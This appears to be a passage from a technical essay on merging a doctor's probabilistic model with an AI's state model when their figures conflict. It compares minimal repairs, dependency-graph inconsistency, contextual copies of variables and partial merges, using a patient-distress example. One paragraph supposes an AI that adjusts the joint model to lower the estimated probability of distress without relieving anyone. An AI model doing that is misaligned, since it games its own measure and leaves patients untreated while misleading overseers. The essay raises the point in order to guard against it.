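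We can then work out how far each claim would have to move if the other two were right, and compare that with the evidence for the claim. The doctor's figure would have to rise to at least 0.2. If it comes from 100 patients, its standard error is about 0.036, so the gap is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. If it comes from 1,000 patients, the gap is 4.4 standard errors. Alternatively, a quarter of the patients in a3 would have to be comfortable. That is unlikely if someone has examined 20 patients in a3 and found them all distressed, since this result would occur only about 0.3% of the time if a quarter were comfortable.

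In the triangle of the doctor, the AI and the hospital's log, the certificate uses all three agreement rates, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. It also relies on the unstated assumption that X, Y and Z each mean the same thing in both pieces that contain them.

### Changing the probabilities

Suppose we trust the correspondence r and change the probabilities. Let L(r) be the smallest total change, summed over the worlds of both models, that allows a joint distribution on r. Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, proves that we can divide this change between the two models in any proportion. For every α from 0 to 1, some joint distribution on r has marginals that differ from the human's probabilities by αL(r) in total and from the AI's by (1 − α)L(r). The theorem requires that every world with positive probability in one model can hold together with some world of positive probability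 in the other.

In the patient example L(r) is 0.1, because moving 0.05 from comfortable to distressed changes two entries by 0.05 each.

| | Comfortable | Distressed | a1 and a2 together | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| AI's side yields (α = 0) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Equal split (α = 0.5) | 0.825 | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.175 |
| Human's side yields (α = 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

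To prove this, we mix a joint distribution that keeps the human's probabilities, with weight 1 − α, and one that keeps the AI's, with weight α. The marginals of a mixture are mixtures of the marginals, so the human's probabilities move a fraction α of the way to their values in the second distribution, and the AI's move a fraction 1 − α of the way to their values in the first.

Changing only one model means treating the other as correct. This is reasonable for the ideal gas law, which Armstrong regards as an approximation to a model of bouncing atoms, but less clearly so for the doctor's model. If we change only that model, we are saying that the doctor overlooks distress in 5% of patients. That may be true, but "distressed" is the doctor's word, and if the doctor would examine those patients and still call them comfortable, the new figure of 0.2 no longer measures what the doctor meant.

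Sample sizes can help us choose α when both errors come from sampling. Suppose the doctor's figure comes from 100 patients and the AI's from 900 different patients. The maximum-likelihood repair pools the 15 distressed patients with the 180 in a3 and sets both probabilities to 0.195, which corresponds to α = 0.9.

Armstrong also suggests L(r) as a measure of how severe an "ontology crisis" is, the disruption when a new way of describing the world replaces an old one. But L(r) weights each situation by its probability, so a conflict over one patient in a thousand can't raise it above 0.002, even if that patient's treatment matters most.

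In every repaired row of the table, distressed and a3 have the same probability, so all distressed patients must be in a3 and none in a2. Nobody claimed this, and r explicitly allows distressed patients in a2. It follows only from changing as little as possible, which means stopping at the first distribution that works.

### Closest joint models and dependency graphs

We can also let the sources' reliability decide how the change is shared. Richardson and Halpern (2020), in *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, introduced graphs whose arrows carry probability distributions that may contradict each other, each with a number β for our confidence in it. For pieces like ours, a joint distribution μ gets the score

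Σ β_S · D(μ_S ‖ P_S), summed over the pieces S,

where μ_S is the marginal of μ on S. D is the relative entropy, the average of log(μ_S/P_S) under μ_S, which is 0 when the two distributions are equal. The lowest score that any joint distribution achieves is the graph's degree of inconsistency. With positive confidence in every piece, it is zero exactly when the pieces are compatible.

With two sources for one variable, there is a formula. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, shows that distributions p and q with confidences b and c have inconsistency

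−(b + c) log Σ (p(x)^b · q(x)^c)^(1/(b+c)), summed over the values x.

The closest distribution is proportional to the terms of this sum, which are weighted geometric means of p and q. The formula applies to the patients because the closest joint distribution on r makes "distressed" and "a3" the same event. With equal confidence of 1 in the doctor's 0.15 and the AI's 0.2, the inconsistency is 0.0044 and the probability of distress becomes 0.174. If we trust the AI nine times as much as the doctor, the probability becomes 0.194. If we have complete confidence in one source, the closest distribution is that source's own, and the inconsistency is the relative entropy multiplied by our confidence in the other source.

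The geometric mean is a better default than multiplying the two distributions and rescaling. Multiplication gives distress a probability of 0.04, far below the probability either source assigns. It also fails when the sources agree, since two sources that both assign 0.7 produce about 0.85, as Richardson and Halpern point out.

In the triangle, with equal confidence in all three pieces, the agreement between X and Y and the agreement between Y and Z each fall from 0.9 to 0.875, while the agreement between X and Z rises from 0.7 to 0.75.

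If a piece gives an event probability zero, any joint distribution that allows the event has an infinite score, however little we trust the piece. If three pieces have X always equal to Y, Y always equal to Z, and X always different from Z, every joint distribution has an infinite score, so none is closest. So if an event never occurred in a small sample, we should give it a small positive probability.

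The usual algorithm for finding a closest joint distribution also fails. Iterative proportional fitting, developed to correct unrepresentative surveys, repeatedly adjusts a starting distribution to fit each constraint in turn. *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration* (2026) extends it from marginals to the distribution of any function of the worlds, which would include coarsening maps. But Csiszár's 1975 convergence theorem, as *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices* (2016) states it, assumes that some distribution satisfies all the constraints. In the patient example none does, and the procedure ends up alternating between a distribution with the doctor's figures and one with the AI's, which are the two extremes of Armstrong's theorem.

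Minimising the score of a dependency graph avoids this problem, but it can be slow. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) proves that approximating the inconsistency closely is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. In *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026) therefore work on a few claims at a time, choosing at each step which to examine and which to change. They warn that fixing one inconsistency can create others among the claims not being examined.

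They also give a reason to restrict what may change. If a graph contains an agent's preferences as well as its beliefs, the agent can reduce a conflict between them by acting, by changing its preferences, or by changing its beliefs about the world (which they call wishful thinking). An AI that could freely adjust the joint model might lower the estimated probability of distress without relieving anyone. It is safer to fix the correspondence and the doctor's values before optimisation starts, and let people revise them separately.

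### Keeping a copy of a variable for each source

So far, we have assumed that a shared word names one variable. Dzhafarov and Kujala drop this assumption in their theory of contextuality-by-default (*Context-Content Systems of Random Variables*, 2015). They identify each variable by its content (what it measures) and its context (the conditions under which it was recorded). The triangle then has six variables, because X, Y and Z each occur in two pieces.

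These six variables always have a joint distribution, since we can make the three pieces independent of one another. Dzhafarov, Kujala and Cervantes (2015) therefore call its existence "not informative" in *Contextuality-by-Default*. An ordinary joint model also requires the copies in each pair to be equal with probability 1, which *Contextuality is About Identity of Random Variables* (2014) calls an identity coupling. Dzhafarov and colleagues ask instead whether every pair of copies can agree as often as their separate distributions allow.

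For a cycle of n yes-or-no variables with values +1 and −1, they calculate the shortfall from this maximum agreement by taking the largest signed sum of the average products, with an odd number of minus signs as before. They then subtract n − 2 and the absolute differences between the averages of the copies, and halve the result, counting a negative result as zero. In the triangle this gives (1.2 − 1 − 0)/2 = 0.1. So if the copies of Y always agree and so do the copies of Z, the doctor's judgement in the human's piece must differ from the judgement in the log for at least 10% of patients.

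The formula also distinguishes a conflict around the cycle from disagreement on an overlap. Suppose the doctor finds distress in 50% of patients in the human's piece and 40% in the log, and the agreement rates stay the same. The two averages are 0 and −0.2, so the formula gives (1.2 − 1 − 0.2)/2 = 0. The different rates of distress would account for the whole conflict.

There are good reasons to take copies seriously. In *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*, Dzhafarov and Kon (2017) argue that apparent failures of probability theory come from misidentifying variables. They say we should label answers to the same question as separate variables when it is asked in a different tone of voice or after a different question, because the answers may differ. As we saw, the same may apply to a doctor who has seen the blood test.

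But the theory doesn't tell us which variables share a content. Dzhafarov and Kujala imagine asking two groups of people whether they like bees, one after a film about killer bees and the other after a film about the dances of honeybees. We could treat the answers as two copies of one variable, or count the film as part of the question. If we count the film, nothing links the two groups' answers, so they can't conflict. Relabeling every variable this way can make any set of pieces consistent, but the resulting model doesn't show how the human's terms relate to the AI's. Splitting a variable into time steps carries the same risk.

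We therefore need separate evidence for the link between copies. We could ask the doctor to judge the same patients with and without the test result, leaving enough time between judgements. If about 10% of the judgements change, keeping two copies is justified. We would still have to decide which copy the doctor's values are about.

### Widening the correspondence or the probabilities

If the exclusion of comfortable patients from a3 is the weakest claim, we can add that pair to r. The new pair needs a probability of at least 0.05, so at least a quarter of the patients in a3 would have to be comfortable, which we can check by examining them.

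We can also replace exact probabilities with intervals. The linear programme still works, with two inequalities in place of each equation. Intervals often describe the sources more accurately, because a doctor who says "15%" may mean "somewhere between 10% and 20%". If 15 of 100 patients were distressed, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.22. This includes the AI's figure of 0.2, so a joint model exists. With 150 of 1,000 patients, the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.17, and the conflict remains if the AI's figure is accurate.

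Another option is to find the narrowest intervals that permit a joint distribution. *Worst-Case Expected Shortfall with Univariate and Bivariate Marginals* (2017) attributes a problem of this kind to Roughgarden and Kearns, who in 2013 allowed both the one-variable and the two-variable marginals to move. If every entry may move by up to ρ, the patient example needs ρ = 0.025, and the triangle needs ρ of about 0.017. These values are useful measures of conflict but a poor basis for the intervals themselves. Wide enough intervals fit any sources, and the narrowest ones that fit leave almost no freedom in choosing the joint distribution, so the answer looks far more precise than the evidence. We should set the width from the evidence for each figure before we look at the conflict.

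### Merging only the compatible part

We can use what the sources agree on without first resolving their conflict. Berrett and Samworth's incompatibility index is based on splitting each marginal distribution into a compatible part and a remainder. We can use the compatible parts as a partial joint model and leave the remainder unassigned.

In the patient example the compatible share is 0.95, and there is only one way to divide it:

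| | a1 | a2 | a3 | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 0.5 | 0.3 | excluded | 0.05 |
| Distressed | excluded | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | |

The doctor's model has 0.05 of comfortable left over, and the AI's has 0.05 of a3 left over. The table thus shows exactly where the two models conflict, and anyone who uses the partial model knows which questions it can't be used to answer. But the partial model isn't much use if the remainder concerns the patients we have to treat. It also has the same defect as the smallest repair, because the largest compatible share leaves no distressed patients in a2. We should treat that zero as a result of the method too.

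A cruder version drops a whole source. Dropping the hospital's log removes the conflict, but it also removes the only direct evidence about how the doctor's judgement relates to the AI's state.

### Is the conflict an error or a mistranslation?

People who average conflicting probabilities treat the conflict as noise around a true joint distribution, while those who relabel the variables or change the correspondence treat it as evidence that the two sources describe different things.

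There is a strong case for averaging when the conflict is small. Raw estimates almost never fit together exactly, even when the true distributions do, so demanding a perfect fit would mean rejecting most correct translations. Two imperfect sources can also correct each other, and a closest joint distribution makes use of this. Richardson argues that minimising inconsistency already underlies many standard methods for training models. A model can also be slightly wrong without any confusion of terms. For example, the ideal gas law gives slightly wrong temperatures, but its "temperature" still corresponds well enough to a quantity in the molecular model.

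Exact frequencies in a single population are always compatible if everyone in it has a value for every variable. So if the conflict persists after more records make the estimates precise, sampling error can't explain it. Either some source is biased, or the variables or the correspondence are wrong. If the correspondence mistranslates between the doctor's concept and the AI's, averaging produces numbers that describe neither.

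Richardson and Halpern give the example of a traveller who thinks guns are illegal in a district with probability 0.95 and "floomps" with probability 0.1. She then learns that "floomp" is probably another word for gun, and now believes the two have the same legal status with probability 0.92. Together with her figure for floomps, this would make the probability that guns are illegal only 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.164. It would be better for her to keep the original figures and look up the law than to settle on a number between 0.164 and 0.95. The conflict may come from confusing two definitions of "gun", and a compromise would discard the figures that could reveal the confusion.

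For the patients, the two explanations make different predictions:

| Further evidence | The doctor's figure is wrong | The correspondence is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor judges 1,000 new patients | about 200 or more distressed | about 150 distressed |
| The doctor examines 20 patients in a3 | all distressed | about 5 or more comfortable |

If the AI's figure is wrong instead, a check of its sensors should find that at most 150 of 1,000 new patients belong in a3. Examining patients in a3 is the most informative of these tests because it checks the exclusion directly. Checking which patients show the conflict is also useful. If it appears only in patients who take a particular drug, the drug may be affecting the sensor, and no single adjustment to the overall probabilities would be right both for patients who take the drug and for those who don't.

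The examination is limited because it takes the doctor's judgement as the standard. Some patients hide their distress, and the AI's state may reflect it when the doctor doesn't notice. If the doctor calls a patient in a3 comfortable but the patient later reports severe pain, the doctor has made a factual error about distress, and we should revise the human's side after all. To distinguish this from a mistranslation, we need evidence that the doctor accepts as bearing on distress, such as the patient's own report.

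If the conflict is larger than sampling error can explain and a decision depends on the human's term, I would not average until someone has made these checks.

### How the choice changes a treatment

Suppose the AI has to decide whether to give a strong painkiller to patients in a3. The doctor values relief from distress at 10 and the drug's side effects at −8. If a patient in a3 is distressed with probability p, treatment has value 10p − 8 and is worthwhile only if p is above 0.8.

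| Response | Probability of distress in a3 | Value of treating one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Change the probabilities and keep r | 1 | 2 |
| Use wider intervals and keep r | 1 | 2 |
| Allow comfortable patients in a3 | 0 to 0.75 | −8 to −0.5 |
| Merge only the compatible part | 0.75 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 |

If we change the probabilities, the AI should treat everyone in a3, whichever side's probabilities we change, because all of these patients still count as distressed under r. If we instead widen r and keep both sets of figures, the AI should treat none of them based on a3 alone. The decision reverses even though the total change L(r) was only 0.1. If we keep two copies of "distressed", one for the doctor's usage and one for the term in the correspondence, the answer depends on which copy the doctor's values are about, since p is 1 for the term in the correspondence but at most 0.75 for the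 doctor's usage.

The partial merge leaves the decision open, which is an advantage here. The doctor could examine each patient in a3 and give the drug only to those in distress. Examining patients first is worth 2p per patient, compared with 10p − 8 for treating everyone and 0 for treating nobody. At p = 0.75, examining is worth 1.5 and the best alternative is to treat nobody, so examining is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 1.5 per patient on the doctor's scale. The examinations would also supply the records needed to decide whether the correspondence was wrong.
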